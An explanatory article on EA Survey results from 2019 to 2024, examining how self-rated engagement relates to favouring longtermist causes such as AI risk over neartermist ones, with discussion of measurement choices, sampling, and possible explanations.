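# Engagement and cause priorities in the EA Survey: the longtermist–neartermist divide

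## How the EA Survey measures engagement and cause priorities

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with money and careers. The philosopher Peter Singer (2026) writes in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* that it has tens of thousands of followers worldwide. Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that it has recently become a political target in the United States, where the Trump administration accuses it of promoting AI "doom".

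Supporters divide their effort among a fairly short list of "cause areas". Global poverty and health is the oldest favourite. Others include animal welfare, climate change, mental health, biosecurity (preventing natural or engineered pandemics), nuclear security and the risks from advanced AI. Some people instead work on "meta" causes, which means building the movement or researching which causes deserve priority. Many arguments about this list stem from longtermism, the view that effects on the very long-term future matter most, or enormously, in deciding how to do good.

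The EA Survey is the main source of data on what people in the effective altruism community think. The research organisation Rethink Priorities runs it every year or two, and anyone in the community can opt in. It drew 2,513 usable responses in 2019, 2,166 in 2020 and 2,078 in 2024, and about 3,000 people rated causes in the 2022 wave. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarises the latest results on causes, from 2024. In each wave since 2019, people who describe themselves as more engaged have given AI risk and similar causes higher priority than those who describe themselves as less engaged. The meaning of this pattern depends a good deal on how the survey team measures engagement and sorts the causes.

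### Who answers

In *Please Take the EA Survey 2024*, the call for responses to the latest wave, Sleegers and Moss (2024) invited anyone who broadly identifies with effective altruism or has any contact with the community, "however loosely". The survey's main section takes about ten minutes.

The analysts then filter the responses. In 2019 they kept only people who answered yes to two screening questions: "Do you broadly subscribe to the basic ideas behind effective altruism?" and "Could you, however loosely, be described as an 'Effective Altruist'?" Respondents also had to confirm that their answers were sincere. About 360 people said no to at least one of the screening questions, and roughly half of those did not finish the survey.

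Nobody knows the make-up of the EA community, so the survey team cannot say how representative its sample is. The team suspects that less involved people are less likely to respond. The filter contributes little to any underrepresentation of this group, since only about 24 of the people it removed in 2019 had placed themselves at the lowest level of engagement.

### The five levels of engagement

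Before 2019, the EA Survey had no direct question about engagement. Ben Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, asked the survey team to identify the 20% of respondents who seemed "most involved and dedicated". Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* report on how people first hear about EA therefore used a proxy, membership of the EA Forum, the movement's main online discussion board. Members made up 20.1% of the sample and were likely to know the more in-depth debates. The report on causes in the same series used the same proxy because many respondents were new to the movement or outside its central groups.

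The team tested Forum membership as a proxy for engagement by comparing Forum members with a second group, people who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge (a promise to give at least a tenth of one's income) and had also changed career because of EA or expected to. This group was about the same size, at 22.9% of respondents, but only about 38% of its members belonged to the Forum. The people who discussed effective altruism and the people who committed money and a career to it were largely different. A commenter under *Please Take the 2018 Effective Altruism Survey* suggested another proxy, attendance at EA Global, the movement's main conference series. Rethink Priorities ended its 2018 report by promising to consider further proxies.

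The 2019 survey brought in a self-rating with five levels. Each level came with a description to help respondents place themselves:

| Level | Involvement described | Use of EA principles in career or giving decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. None | Has heard of effective altruism but does not follow it | Not mentioned |
| 2. Mild | A few articles, podcasts or events; for example, about five hours on the 80,000 Hours website | Not mentioned |
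| 3. Moderate | Several of these; for example, subscribing to a podcast or going regularly to a local group | Sometimes |
| 4. Considerable | Extensive contact; for example, attending EA Global, applying for career coaching or organising a meetup | Often |
| 5. High | Heavy involvement in the community, perhaps leading a group or working at an EA-aligned organisation | Heavy |

For most analyses the team merges levels 1 to 3 into "low engagement" and levels 4 and 5 into "high engagement". Highly engaged respondents made up 44% of the sample in 2019, 49% in 2020 and 55% in 2022, though some of that rise may come from changes in who chose to answer. The definition of high engagement still stays constant, unlike the earlier proxy, Forum membership, which covered a larger share of respondents every year, rising from 20.1% in 2018 to 38.5% in 2020.

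### Whether the scale tracks real involvement

A self-rating of engagement is useful only if it matches what people have done. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* report on engagement, 74% of level-5 respondents had attended EA Global, compared with almost none at levels 2 and 3. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the description of level 4 gives EA Global as an example, so attendees who rated themselves highly were following the prompt. The share who had applied for a job at an EA organisation rose more steadily from level to level. Donating was so common at every level that it was a poor indicator of engagement.

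Activities that the level descriptions do not mention are a better test. In 2019, people at levels 4 and 5 were more likely to have posted or commented on the EA Forum. In 2020, more than 80% of Forum members placed themselves at level 4 or 5, as did 69% of local group members. The descriptions also do not mention the Giving What We Can pledge, which a majority of level-5 respondents in 2020 had taken. No more than about a quarter of those at levels 1 to 3 had changed career because of EA or given over 10% of their income.

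The team also ran a multiple correspondence analysis in 2019 and 2020. This technique uses many yes-or-no answers to place respondents on a map, with people who gave similar answers close together. The analyst then interprets the map's main dimensions. In 2019 the two main dimensions ran from people who belonged to no EA groups to people active in many ways at once, and self-rated engagement followed the same pattern. These two dimensions accounted for 14% of the variance, which is typical for the method but leaves most of the differences between respondents unexplained. The 2020 map was based on group memberships and activities, and its first dimension also lined up well with self-rated engagement.

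The scale measures participation in the community. Rethink Priorities said this is different from dedication or impact, and called the scale "an imperfect proxy". It also pointed to a geographical bias, because people who live near London or San Francisco, where EA Global conferences are more frequent, can meet the examples for level 4 more easily than equally keen people who live far away. In the 2019 data, respondents outside the United States and Europe had the largest shares at the bottom two levels, while the United Kingdom had the largest share at level 5, at 31%.

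### A hard case: the donor with an outside career

Each description on the engagement scale combines involvement with use of EA principles, so a respondent whose levels differ on the two has to choose which to answer. Suppose a surgeon gives a third of her salary to malaria charities and checks a charity evaluator's recommendations once a year, but has never been to a conference and knows no other effective altruists. She belongs at level 2 for involvement but level 5 for use of EA principles, since she uses them to make her largest financial decision. If she goes by the examples in the descriptions, she ends up in the low-engagement group with people who once listened to a podcast.

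Results from 2024 suggest that donors often do end up in the less engaged group. Asked for their main approach to doing good, 37.8% of less engaged respondents chose effective giving, compared with 17.4% of the highly engaged. For full-time work on an impactful cause, the figures were 11.7% and 42.4%. These figures do not measure how much anyone gave, so they cannot show how many large donors are in the less engaged group.

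Grayden, a commenter on the 2022 cause results, objected that the engagement scale is based mainly on direct work and so classes people with outside careers as less engaged "even if they are just as committed". He suspected that this also explains part of the difference in cause priorities. David Moss, who has co-written the survey's reports since 2018, strongly agreed that engagement is not the same as commitment or impact. A commenter on *EA Survey Series 2018 Subscribers and Identifiers* was less interested in how involved people say they are than in identifying those who contribute most, by signs such as full-time EA work or donations of over $5,000 a year.

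### Rating the causes

The cause question has kept much the same form since 2015. Respondents see a list of causes and say how much priority effective altruists should give each one, on a five-point scale:

1. no resources at all
2. not a priority, but some resources
3. significant resources, though less than the top priorities
4. a near-top priority
5. the top priority

Respondents can give several causes the same rating, so the question measures how much they favor each cause without making them choose between causes. In 2019, 16.5% of those who named a top priority named more than one, despite a prompt meant to limit this.

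In 2018 the team began to ask separately about biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects), and in 2020 it added movement building and "broad longtermism" to the list of causes. In 2024 a commenter called huw complained that the label "mental health" was ambiguous, because it could mean a global health problem or the wellbeing of effective altruists themselves. Sleegers confirmed that it meant the global problem and added a clarification to the question while the survey was running.

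With a dozen ratings per person, the team looked for a simpler description. In 2020 it ran an exploratory factor analysis, which examines which ratings rise and fall together and infers a smaller number of underlying attitudes. Three came out. The team called them longtermist, neartermist and meta, and averaged the ratings within each group. For the 2022 wave, Elsey and Moss (2024), in *EA Survey: Cause Prioritization*, reduced the main contrast to a single number:

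LT − NT = (AI risk + biosecurity + nuclear security + other existential risks) ÷ 4 − (global poverty + mental health) ÷ 2

A hypothetical respondent who rates AI risk 5, biosecurity 4, nuclear security 3 and other existential risks 4 has a longtermist average of 4. If she rates global poverty 4 and mental health 2, her neartermist average is 3 and her score is the difference, +1. Scores can range from −4 to +4, and a positive score means a lean towards the longtermist causes.

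However, averages can hide strong convictions. Suppose another respondent thinks global poverty is the top priority, rates mental health 1 and gives every longtermist cause a 3. His neartermist average is also 3, so he scores zero even though he puts poverty first. Elsey and Moss had a related worry that poverty and mental health can have quite different links with respondents' other characteristics, so they reported the two separately alongside the combined score.

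Animal welfare is one of two causes that fit the scheme badly. It was only weakly connected to its factor in 2020, and Moss has noted that it is about as closely associated with biosecurity as with global poverty. The score leaves it out, so a respondent who cares mainly about farmed animals gets a number based entirely on causes that matter less to her.

Climate change is hard to classify for a different reason. People who rate it highly also tend to rate the neartermist causes highly, yet its worst effects lie decades or centuries ahead. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* report on causes, 46% of respondents who had called climate change a top priority chose the long-term future when made to pick one broad area, more than chose any other. Elsey and Moss put climate change under "Other" in 2022. Rethink Priorities had already written in 2018 that the boundaries of the broader clusters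 were unclear, and that concern for the long-term future might also motivate support for animal welfare or better decision-making.

### The dispute over the labels

In a reply to Elsey and Moss, a commenter called JWS argued that the problem extends beyond a few causes that fit the labels poorly. JWS saw longtermism as a justification for working on some causes over others, which a list of causes cannot represent. Someone who cares only about people alive today can still fear nuclear war, given how many near misses there have been. They can also support biosecurity because of the recent pandemic, without considering future generations. Many people who work on AI risk expect the danger within their own lifetimes. Conversely, a longtermist might support economic growth in poor countries because it compounds. JWS worried that using the labels prominently would harden a division in the community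 that the data did not really support.

Moss accepted much of this. The reports warn that people may support a "longtermist" cause for reasons other than longtermism, and he defended the labels as established shorthand for causes whose ratings correlate with one another. He argued that "existential risk" would be no better, because the cluster had also included broad longtermism. He also reported that the LT − NT score correlates at r = 0.457 with agreement with an explicit statement of longtermism, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Moss called this "appreciably strong" for a noisy score and a single question, which is fair by the standards of survey research, but agreement with the statement accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the score (0.457 squared is 0.21).

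Moss agreed with JWS more than the correlation alone would suggest. He thought the split between the two clusters had more to do with how people treat evidence and uncertainty than with their attitude to the future. Comfort with "low-probability, high-impact interventions" predicted the score about as well as agreement with longtermism did. One of the alternative labels JWS had listed, Laura Duffy's "Empirical EA vs Reason-driven EA", is consistent with this view.

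The question came up again over the 2024 results, when a commenter called Yarrow asked why anyone would class AI risk as longtermist if it might arrive within ten years. By then the team had stopped calculating the LT − NT score and instead asked respondents to divide EA's resources between longtermist causes, near-term causes that help humans, near-term causes that help animals, and everything else. Moss replied that people who rated AI risk highly allocated almost twice as much to longtermist causes and less to near-term ones.

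That is weaker evidence about motives than it first appears, because the category's full name was "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)". A person worried about an AI disaster in the 2030s could reasonably put their money there without caring about the distant future. Moss's other evidence avoids this problem because it uses an explicit statement of longtermism that does not mention catastrophes. People who agreed more with that statement also tended to give AI risk higher priority in 2024.

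### Agreement with longtermism itself

Direct questions about longtermism do not rely on the labels, but the answers depend heavily on the wording. This may explain some of the apparent drop in support between 2020 and 2022. In 2020, 68.5% of respondents agreed with a statement of longtermism and 17.7% disagreed. In 2022, 46% agreed and 37% disagreed.

The 2020 and 2022 figures almost certainly come from different questions. In 2022, respondents rated their agreement with the strong claim that, for anyone trying to do good, the effect of their actions on the far future is "the most important consideration". Elsey and Moss introduced this item among a set of ideas they were asking about for the first time. When Moss gave the 2020 figure, he described the item only as "an explicit statement of longtermism", without quoting it. As Moss has pointed out, a person can give the far future great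 weight without calling it the most important consideration, so the 22-point drop doesn't measure a change in opinion. The team repeated the 2022 item in 2024, and average agreement fell by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale.

The 2022 answers were also bimodal, with "somewhat agree" and "somewhat disagree" each more common than the neutral answer. The near-neutral average therefore reflects division more than indifference. The survey reaches a larger share of highly engaged people than of less engaged people, so Moss expects disagreement with longtermism to be more common in the wider community than in the sample.

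## How cause priorities differ by engagement, 2019 to 2024

The 2024 survey has the latest results on how priorities vary with engagement. The team ran no full survey in 2025 and planned the next one for 2026. About 1,850 people rated the individual causes in 2024. The two engagement groups differed clearly in how they would divide EA's resources.

### The 2024 results

| Category | Highly engaged | Less engaged | Everyone |
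|---|---|---|---|
| Longtermist | 38.9% | 29.7% | 35.0% |
| Near-term, helping humans | 29.6% | 45.8% | 36.6% |
| Near-term, helping animals | 26.1% | about 22% | 24.3% |

The largest gap is in near-term causes that help humans, where the less engaged group's average was 16 points higher. The gap for longtermist causes was about 9 points. Ballan describes the highly engaged as giving "slightly" more or less to each category, but appears to be comparing them with the whole sample. The highly engaged make up more than half of that sample, so the comparison understates the gap between the two groups.

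The less engaged group's 22% for animals is an estimate. It is based on about 57% of respondents being highly engaged, a share implied by the overall averages for the other two categories. The difference between the groups is only about 4 points, but it runs in the same direction as the difference for longtermist causes. More engaged people give higher priority than less engaged people to both longtermist causes and animals, and lower priority to near-term help for humans, so a simple contrast between long-term and near-term causes misses part of the pattern.

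Highly engaged respondents still gave more to the two near-term categories (55.7%) than to longtermist causes (38.9%). These shares are slightly too high because the team averaged each category only over the respondents who filled it in, and the four overall averages add up to about 106%. That 6-point excess is too small to reverse a 17-point lead. The question's layout could matter more, because near-term causes had two boxes and longtermist causes had one, and people dividing up a total often spread it across the available boxes.

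In 2024, highly engaged respondents rated AI risk, movement building and animal welfare higher than less engaged respondents did, while the less engaged gave higher ratings to climate change and to global health and poverty. The two groups rated biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks about the same, so their disagreement over longtermist causes was mostly about AI.

Other differences between the groups, such as age or gender, might have produced this pattern. To check, the team ran regressions, which estimate how ratings vary with one characteristic while holding others fixed. The models included age, year of joining EA, ethnicity, gender, student status and engagement. Engagement was the strongest predictor of priorities. In the models of resource allocation, it was the only substantial predictor, although men allocated marginally more to longtermist causes and students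 marginally less to near-term human causes.

The team originally included US residence but dropped it after finding that a few countries with unusual results, such as the Philippines and India, were probably behind the apparent effect. More flexible models that used all the demographic data predicted the ratings no better than the simple ones, which supports the choice of model. However, a regression can only adjust for what the team measured, and "strongest predictor" here means the strongest of the six predictors in the model.

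### Earlier waves

The same broad pattern appeared in 2019, when the survey first included the engagement scale. Among the 2,033 respondents who rated at least one cause that year, those who called themselves highly engaged gave longtermist causes higher average ratings than less engaged respondents did. People who belonged to none of the main EA groups rated climate change and global poverty higher than group members did.

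Respondents with no engagement seemed more favourable to the long-term future as a broad area than those with mild or moderate engagement, yet they gave specific causes such as AI risk some of the lowest ratings. Very few people reported no engagement, so the result may be noise.

Engagement left most of the variation in respondents' cause priorities unexplained in the 2019 regressions. Models of the ratings for individual causes accounted for only 2% to 11% of the variation between respondents. A separate model of which broad area respondents chose when they had to pick one accounted for about 15%.

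Some associations were still fairly large. Members of LessWrong, a site where people have long discussed AI risk, had 2.5 times the odds of calling AI risk a top priority (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 3.4). They were also about 20 percentage points more likely to choose the long-term future as their broad area. People who had received career coaching from 80,000 Hours were 15 points more likely to choose it.

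The 2019 models also included self-rated engagement, but its effect was not among the largest. Those models included membership of several groups and other signs of involvement, which overlap heavily with self-rated engagement, and it is hard to separate the effects of correlated predictors in a regression. The later models had only one measure of involvement, so its estimated effect could include what those signs have in common. The difference between the models therefore doesn't show that engagement became more important after 2019.

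Rethink Priorities warned readers not to infer "too large a relationship" between involvement and cause priorities, because its measures were imperfect and the survey might have missed other influences. Many of the confidence intervals included both meaningful and negligible effects. The team also applied multiple correspondence analysis, the mapping technique it had used to study engagement, to 1,307 respondents. The most active people tended to rank AI risk highest, while the least active tended to rank climate change highest. Animal welfare also ranked higher among active members, though diet mattered as well.

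In 2020 the team looked at each of the five engagement levels separately and found that average support for longtermist and meta causes rose with engagement, while average support for neartermist causes fell. This graded pattern shows that the gap in priorities does not depend on where the team draws the line between high and low engagement. Women and other non-male respondents rated neartermist causes higher than men did at every level, but among more engaged respondents there was no gender difference in support for longtermist causes.

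The 2022 wave was larger, with 3,567 respondents according to Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2022* report on demographics. As a more intuitive measure than average scores, Elsey and Moss looked at which kinds of cause received each person's highest rating, whether or not that rating was a 5. Among the highly engaged, 47% gave their highest rating to a longtermist cause but no neartermist one, and 13% did the reverse. The less engaged were more evenly split, at 26% and 31% respectively.

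Those figures leave out the roughly 40% of each group who gave their highest rating to both kinds of cause, or to neither, as someone who puts animal welfare first would. The list also gave longtermist causes a slight advantage, because it had five of them and only three neartermist ones. That might inflate the longtermist lead overall, but it cannot easily explain the difference between the two engagement groups, because both saw the same list.

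Ratings of individual causes in 2022 followed a similar pattern. On average, highly engaged respondents rated AI risk highest and also rated biosecurity above global poverty. They rated climate change especially low. Less engaged respondents rated climate change above most other causes, though still below global poverty. In the regressions, engagement again tended to have the largest associations, including a positive one with animal welfare. Older people leaned more towards neartermist causes, and men towards longtermist ones.

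A supplementary survey of about 600 people, run from December 2023 to January 2024, was the first to ask what share of resources each cause should receive. On average, respondents gave 29.7% to global health and development, 23.2% to AI risk, 16.0% to other existential risks and 23.8% to farmed and wild animals combined. As in the other waves, more engaged respondents gave more to AI risk and farmed animals and less to global health. But more and less engaged respondents ranked the causes in the same order, and Elsey and Moss wrote that the results "did not dramatically differ" among the highly engaged alone.

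### What changed between the waves

These results can't show whether the gap has grown, because the measures differ from year to year. The 47% from 2022 is a share of people, while the 38.9% from 2024 is an average share of resources, so the difference between them does not mean that highly engaged respondents lost interest in longtermist causes. The 2024 report warns against treating the new categories as direct replacements for the older longtermist and neartermist scores. The 2023 allocations are more similar to those of 2024, but they came from a smaller survey with six categories instead of four.

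Ratings of a single cause are easier to compare across waves because the five-point scale stayed much the same, but the averages can still change when different people answer. The highly engaged share of the sample grew from wave to wave, though Moss (2021) cautioned in *EA Survey 2020*, his report on engagement, that such shifts may reflect only changes in who responds.

The effect on the headline results is modest. If each group had held its 2022 views throughout, the rise from 44% in 2019 to 55% in 2022 would have added about 2 points to the share of respondents who gave their highest rating only to longtermist causes, and taken about 2 points from the neartermist share. Moss also pointed out that support for AI risk, biosecurity and nuclear security rose in both engagement groups between 2019 and 2022. The changing sample therefore cannot account for all of the increase in support for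 longtermist causes.

### How the results depend on who answers

A larger problem is that every wave overrepresents highly engaged people. Election pollsters can correct a lopsided sample against benchmarks such as voting records, but Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* explains that the survey team has few or none. One can still work out how much the 2022 result would change under different assumptions about the community.

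Start with the sample itself, where about 55% of respondents were highly engaged:

- Only longtermist causes rated highest: (0.55 × 47%) + (0.45 × 26%) = 37.6%
- Only neartermist causes rated highest: (0.55 × 13%) + (0.45 × 31%) = 21.1%

These match the overall figures that Elsey and Moss published, 37.6% and 21%. Changing the weights then gives an estimate for a community with a different make-up:

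| Highly engaged share of the community | Only longtermist causes highest | Only neartermist causes highest |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 38% | 21% |
| 36% | 34% | 25% |
| 30% | 32% | 26% |
| 13% | 29% | 29% |

The longtermist lead shrinks as the share of highly engaged people falls, and disappears when that share is about 13%. Whether longtermism leads overall therefore depends on how many less engaged people there are and which of them count as part of the community.

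Rethink Priorities used the 2019 survey to make the best available estimate of the number of highly engaged EAs. It checked how many people had taken the survey in groups whose size it knew from other sources. The share was about 39% among people who answered a poll in a Slack workspace shared by three EA organisations, about 40% among active EA Forum users, and 43% among regular attendees at local groups. Most of these people would be at engagement levels 4 and 5, so the team concluded that it had sampled around 40% of the highly engaged. With 926 such respondents, that implies a population of about 2,315.

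The number of people at level 3 was harder to estimate. There would be about 4,800 people at levels 3 to 5 if the survey had reached 30% of those at level 3, and about 9,600 if it had reached only 10%. The team's central estimate was 6,500, which makes the highly engaged about 36% of the community. At that share, the longtermist lead in 2022 would be about 9 points, compared with more than 16 in the sample.

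The estimate leaves out levels 1 and 2, which include people who have only read a few articles. Rethink Priorities considered level 3 a plausible minimum for membership of the community. A looser definition could change the result completely. If the community had about 18,000 members, the 2,315 highly engaged people would make up 13% of it. Peter Singer's figure of tens of thousands of followers would put the community above that size, as would counting the more than 24,000 people who donated through the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2017.

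All of these calculations assume that people who did not answer have the same views as respondents in the same engagement group. That could be wrong in either direction. Most of the less engaged respondents are at level 3, and the 2020 results suggest that people at lower levels would lean further towards neartermist causes. But Rethink Priorities had heard that some senior figures in EA worried about being identifiable from their answers. If they did not take part and favoured longtermist causes more than other highly engaged people, the survey would understate support at the top of the scale. The calculation also applies a community estimate from 2019 to views from 2022, so it is more useful for showing how sensitive the lead is than for estimating its true size.

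### AE Studio's conflicting survey

A 2024 survey seems to contradict this pattern. AE Studio, a company that researches AI alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), surveyed about 250 people who spent more than five hours a week working on an EA cause. It recruited them through posts on the EA Forum and LessWrong and donated $40 to charity for each eligible response. These people should be highly engaged by most standards, yet according to *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, they found global health and animal welfare more promising than AI risk.

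Respondents still rated AI risk as promising, at an average of 3.84 on a five-point scale, but they expected the community to rate it much higher, at 4.43. Only about 30% thought EA's shift towards longtermist causes had been positive, and about 35% disagreed. About 25% thought longtermist causes should be EA's primary focus, while 45% did not. AE Studio originally summarized these results by calling effective altruists "lukewarm" about longtermism.

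In the comments, David Moss called the claim about causes "over-stated". He thought the averages hid a division between highly engaged people, who favour longtermist causes, and less engaged people, who favour neartermist ones. Cameron Berg, replying for AE Studio, argued that the company's results did not support this account, because almost everyone in its sample was highly engaged. The EA Survey had sampled a much broader group, including people who were earning to give or still deciding what to do.

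Moss then looked only at closely involved respondents. More than 500 people in the EA Survey worked for EA organisations and more than 800 did direct work, and both groups gave AI risk and biosecurity the highest priority. This is a strong reply to Berg's point about engagement, because if active involvement alone explained AE Studio's result, these groups should have looked more like its sample.

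A more important difference is probably that AE Studio surveyed technical alignment researchers separately and left them out of its survey of effective altruists. The EA Survey makes no such exclusion. Leaving out people who work on making AI safe would tend to lower the average rating of AI risk, but the published figures do not show by how much.

Berg also noted that AE Studio had asked how promising each cause was, whereas the EA Survey asks about priority for resources. People can call every cause promising without thinking about trade-offs. Moss agreed that this might explain some of the difference, and added that "promising" can suggest something new and undeveloped. He admitted that this explanation works poorly for global health, one of the oldest and largest causes in EA.

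Berg also cited Rethink Priorities' research on why people were dissatisfied with EA, in which some respondents had complained of too little attention to animals and global health. Moss replied that these complaints came from a follow-up category of only 38 people, eight of whom had mentioned animals and four global poverty, and so were little evidence of which causes the community rated highest. Of all the dissatisfied respondents, 16% had mentioned too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism. Both men accepted that a significant minority thought the community focused too much on these causes.

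They never fully agreed on how to describe the rest. Berg said he would have used "divided" if the answers had formed two peaks, but they clustered around the middle and leaned slightly negative. He offered to reconsider "lukewarm", and the heading now reads "EAs are not collectively aligned about longtermism". Moss said "lukewarm" had never been his main objection. He thought people could favour longtermist causes themselves and still be neutral about the community's shift, or dislike how it had happened.

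The answers about a "primary focus" are easiest to reconcile with the EA Survey. Highly engaged respondents in 2024 gave longtermist causes the largest share of resources, but well under half. Someone with those views could reasonably say that longtermist causes should not be EA's primary focus. The low ranking of AI risk is harder to explain. AE Studio's survey cannot show whether priorities change with engagement, because it included very few people who were less engaged.

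## Why more engaged respondents favour longtermist causes

Each wave of the EA Survey records people's engagement and priorities at the same time, so regressions on the data cannot establish whether engagement affects priorities or priorities affect engagement. The gap between engagement groups could arise because involvement changed people's minds, because people who disliked the movement's direction drifted away, or because some earlier trait made people both keener to get involved and more worried about AI.

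### Changes of mind

If involvement persuades people, many members should have switched causes, mostly towards longtermist ones, and the highly engaged should have switched most often. When Rethink Priorities asked about switching in 2019, 42% of the 1,944 people who answered prioritised a different cause from the one they had favoured when they first got involved. Highly engaged respondents appeared more likely to have switched than less engaged ones.

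Of the 784 people who described their original cause, 57% had started with global poverty. Climate change came a distant second, at 11%. The team did not ask switchers directly what they prioritised now, so it looked at which broad area they picked when they could choose only one. About 54% picked the long-term future, compared with 41% of the whole sample. From these figures one can work out the share among people who had never switched:

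(41% − 0.42 × 54%) ÷ 0.58 ≈ 32%

People who had switched causes since joining EA were much more likely than those who hadn't to favour the long-term future. By contrast, 84% of the people who picked global poverty had not switched. The data on specific top priorities, rather than broad areas, show that people who had started with poverty were spread across many causes. AI risk was the most common destination, but only a minority had moved there.

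This is good evidence that people in EA change their minds, and in the direction we would expect if persuasion were at work. It is weaker evidence that persuasion explains the gap, because the published figures do not show where highly engaged switchers ended up compared with less engaged ones. The sample also includes only people who were still around to answer, so it misses anyone who moved from AI to global poverty and then left. People may also change their minds before they become more engaged. For example, a student might be convinced by a book about AI risk and only then start applying for jobs and going to conferences.

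Some apparent converts to longtermism may have held the same views all along. Ben Todd argued in *New data suggests the ‘leaders’’ priorities represent the core of the community* (2020) that highly engaged members largely share the priorities of EA's leaders. A commenter on his post had cared about the long-run future since about 2009 but looked like a recent convert because they had not known how to act on it until much later.

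### Departure and withdrawal

Differential attrition means that one kind of member leaves, or stops answering the survey, at a higher rate than another. If people who favour neartermist causes are more likely to leave as they get to know the movement, the highly engaged people who remain will be more longtermist even if nobody has changed their mind.

Denise, another commenter on Todd's post, suggested that people who are unconvinced by longtermism may stay in the community but feel less attached to it. They may then rate themselves as less engaged, while donating as much as before and keeping the same career plans. Other commenters disagreed about how often people leave over longtermism. One knew many more people who had converted to it than had left because of it, while another had the opposite impression.

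People who leave EA rarely fill in the survey, so the evidence on departure is indirect. In 2019, 18% of 1,934 respondents said their interest in EA had fallen over the previous year. Among those who explained the drop, the most common reason was having become too busy (17.7%), followed by differing cause preferences (11.7%). Respondents in the second group often complained that one cause area had come to dominate. That group is only about 33 people, if those with falling interest gave explanations as often as others whose interest had changed.

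Satisfaction ratings cover far more respondents. Moss found in the 2020 data that people who gave longtermist causes high priority were more satisfied with the community, as were those who favoured meta causes or animal welfare relative to other causes. Those who favoured neartermist causes relative to others were slightly less satisfied. Highly engaged people tend to rate longtermist causes, meta causes and animal welfare higher, which fits the idea that people stay involved when the community shares their priorities. EA's choice of causes and its lack of diversity were the two most common complaints among people who explained low ratings.

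In 2022 the survey team also asked respondents how likely they were to still be involved in three years. The LT − NT score correlated with expecting to stay (r = 0.29) and with satisfaction with the community (r = 0.25). Both associations held in regressions that included engagement, so higher engagement alone does not explain them. Still, only 5.1% of respondents thought they were unlikely to stay, and these expectations may be a poor guide to who leaves.

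In December 2023 and January 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 398 community members for any reasons for low satisfaction, and 304 gave at least one. Of those 304, 22% (about 67 people, or 17% of the 398) named cause prioritisation as a very important reason, and 16% (about 49 people, or 12% of the 398) complained of too much focus on AI or longtermism. The two groups largely overlap. All of these people were still involved enough to answer a survey, and Moss saw no obvious link between particular complaints and lower satisfaction.

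Some results from 2019 count against departure as the main explanation. People who rated any given cause highly were either more likely to report growing interest or no different from everyone else. If people who favoured global poverty work had been losing interest faster than others, high ratings for that cause should have been associated with falling interest. But the model explained only about 5% of the variation, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

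The team also asked respondents about people they knew who had disengaged. The most common explanations were a lack of interest in EA's ideas (31%), bad experiences with other members (30%) and a lack of opportunities to put the ideas into practice (28%). Disputes over causes were not among the leading reasons. But the question was about people who might have been a good fit for the community, so respondents may have left out those with the deepest disagreements.

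Moss also compared people who had joined EA in the same year. Highly engaged people were still more longtermist within these cohorts, so their longer time in EA can't be the only reason for the difference. Within each engagement level, priorities varied little with time in EA. This is some evidence against explanations that rely on gradual change, whether because people are persuaded or because they leave.

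The exception was the most engaged group, in which long-standing members were visibly less neartermist than recent ones. Moss said members leaving would produce roughly this pattern, but found it odd that it would occur only in this group. He called the results "perhaps weakly suggestive". They come from a single year, so they cannot show whether the older cohorts had changed their minds, lost members or held different views from the start.

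### Whether the scale builds in the result

Grayden's objection that the engagement scale favours direct work over outside careers also raises a problem of circularity. The scale gives working at an EA-aligned organisation as an example of level 5. If most jobs at these organisations are in AI safety, someone who wants to fight malaria will probably work elsewhere and choose a lower level. Todd raised a similar worry about his own analysis. Vaipan, a commenter on *EA Survey*, thought the problem was growing because AI safety jobs increasingly dominated the 80,000 Hours job board, while people who found global health jobs outside EA went uncounted.

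One way to test this is to use a measure of involvement that does not depend on getting a job or a conference place. Todd used EA Forum membership and found that members had similar priorities to people at level 5. In Rethink Priorities' 2019 regressions, which also included self-rated engagement, Forum members' odds of prioritising global poverty were about half those of non-members.

Anyone can join the Forum without an employer's approval. Moss considered membership a more robust measure of engagement than the self-rating because the Forum has at least some diversity of causes, whereas hiring and conference attendance select more directly for longtermism. Selection can still affect membership, because people who are tired of reading about AI can stop using the Forum. Members' priorities had moved only slightly towards longtermism since 2017, but Moss thought people who disagreed might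 have left before then.

Todd also looked at how long people had been involved, a measure that does not depend on who gets hired, and again found a tilt towards longtermist causes. Denise's objection applies especially to this check, since long-standing members are the ones who stayed.

The Giving What We Can pledge avoids more of the circularity, because people can take it without knowing anyone else in the movement. In his reply to Grayden under *EA Survey*, Moss reported that pledge-takers in the sample favoured longtermist over neartermist causes significantly more than other respondents did. He found this surprising, perhaps because in the 2019 results, people who first got involved in EA through Giving What We Can were 10 percentage points more likely to choose global poverty as their broad area.

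The pledge result makes it unlikely that access to jobs and conferences explains the whole gap, but it does not show how much that access contributes, because many pledge-takers are also deeply involved in other ways. Testing Grayden's objection directly would require separate results for pledge-takers with careers outside EA, which Moss did not report. Even those results could not rule out an effect from people leaving the community, because pledge-takers who lose touch with it are unlikely to answer the survey.

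### The influence of funders and organisations

People may also change their minds because some causes have more money and institutional support. Devon Fritz, another commenter on *EA Survey*, cited an estimate by Joel Tan that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy supplied 72% of all meta funding, most of it for longtermist work. Fritz was not surprised that a well-funded area had many supporters, and suggested adjusting the survey results for this advantage.

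In his reply, Moss considered reducing longtermism's lead by a factor of three or four, in line with the funding gap. In 2022, people who gave their highest rating only to longtermist causes outnumbered those who gave it only to neartermist causes by about 1.8 to 1. Dividing that ratio by three gives 0.6 to 1, which would put neartermist causes ahead. Among the highly engaged, the ratio was 3.6 to 1, so dividing by four would also reverse it, but narrowly, to 0.9 to 1.

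Moss agreed with the arithmetic but doubted that influence rises in proportion to money. He expected strongly diminishing returns and thought much meta funding went on things other than persuading existing members. If, for illustration, influence grew with the square root of funding, four times the money would bring only twice the influence, and the highly engaged would still favour longtermist causes by about 1.8 to 1 after the adjustment.

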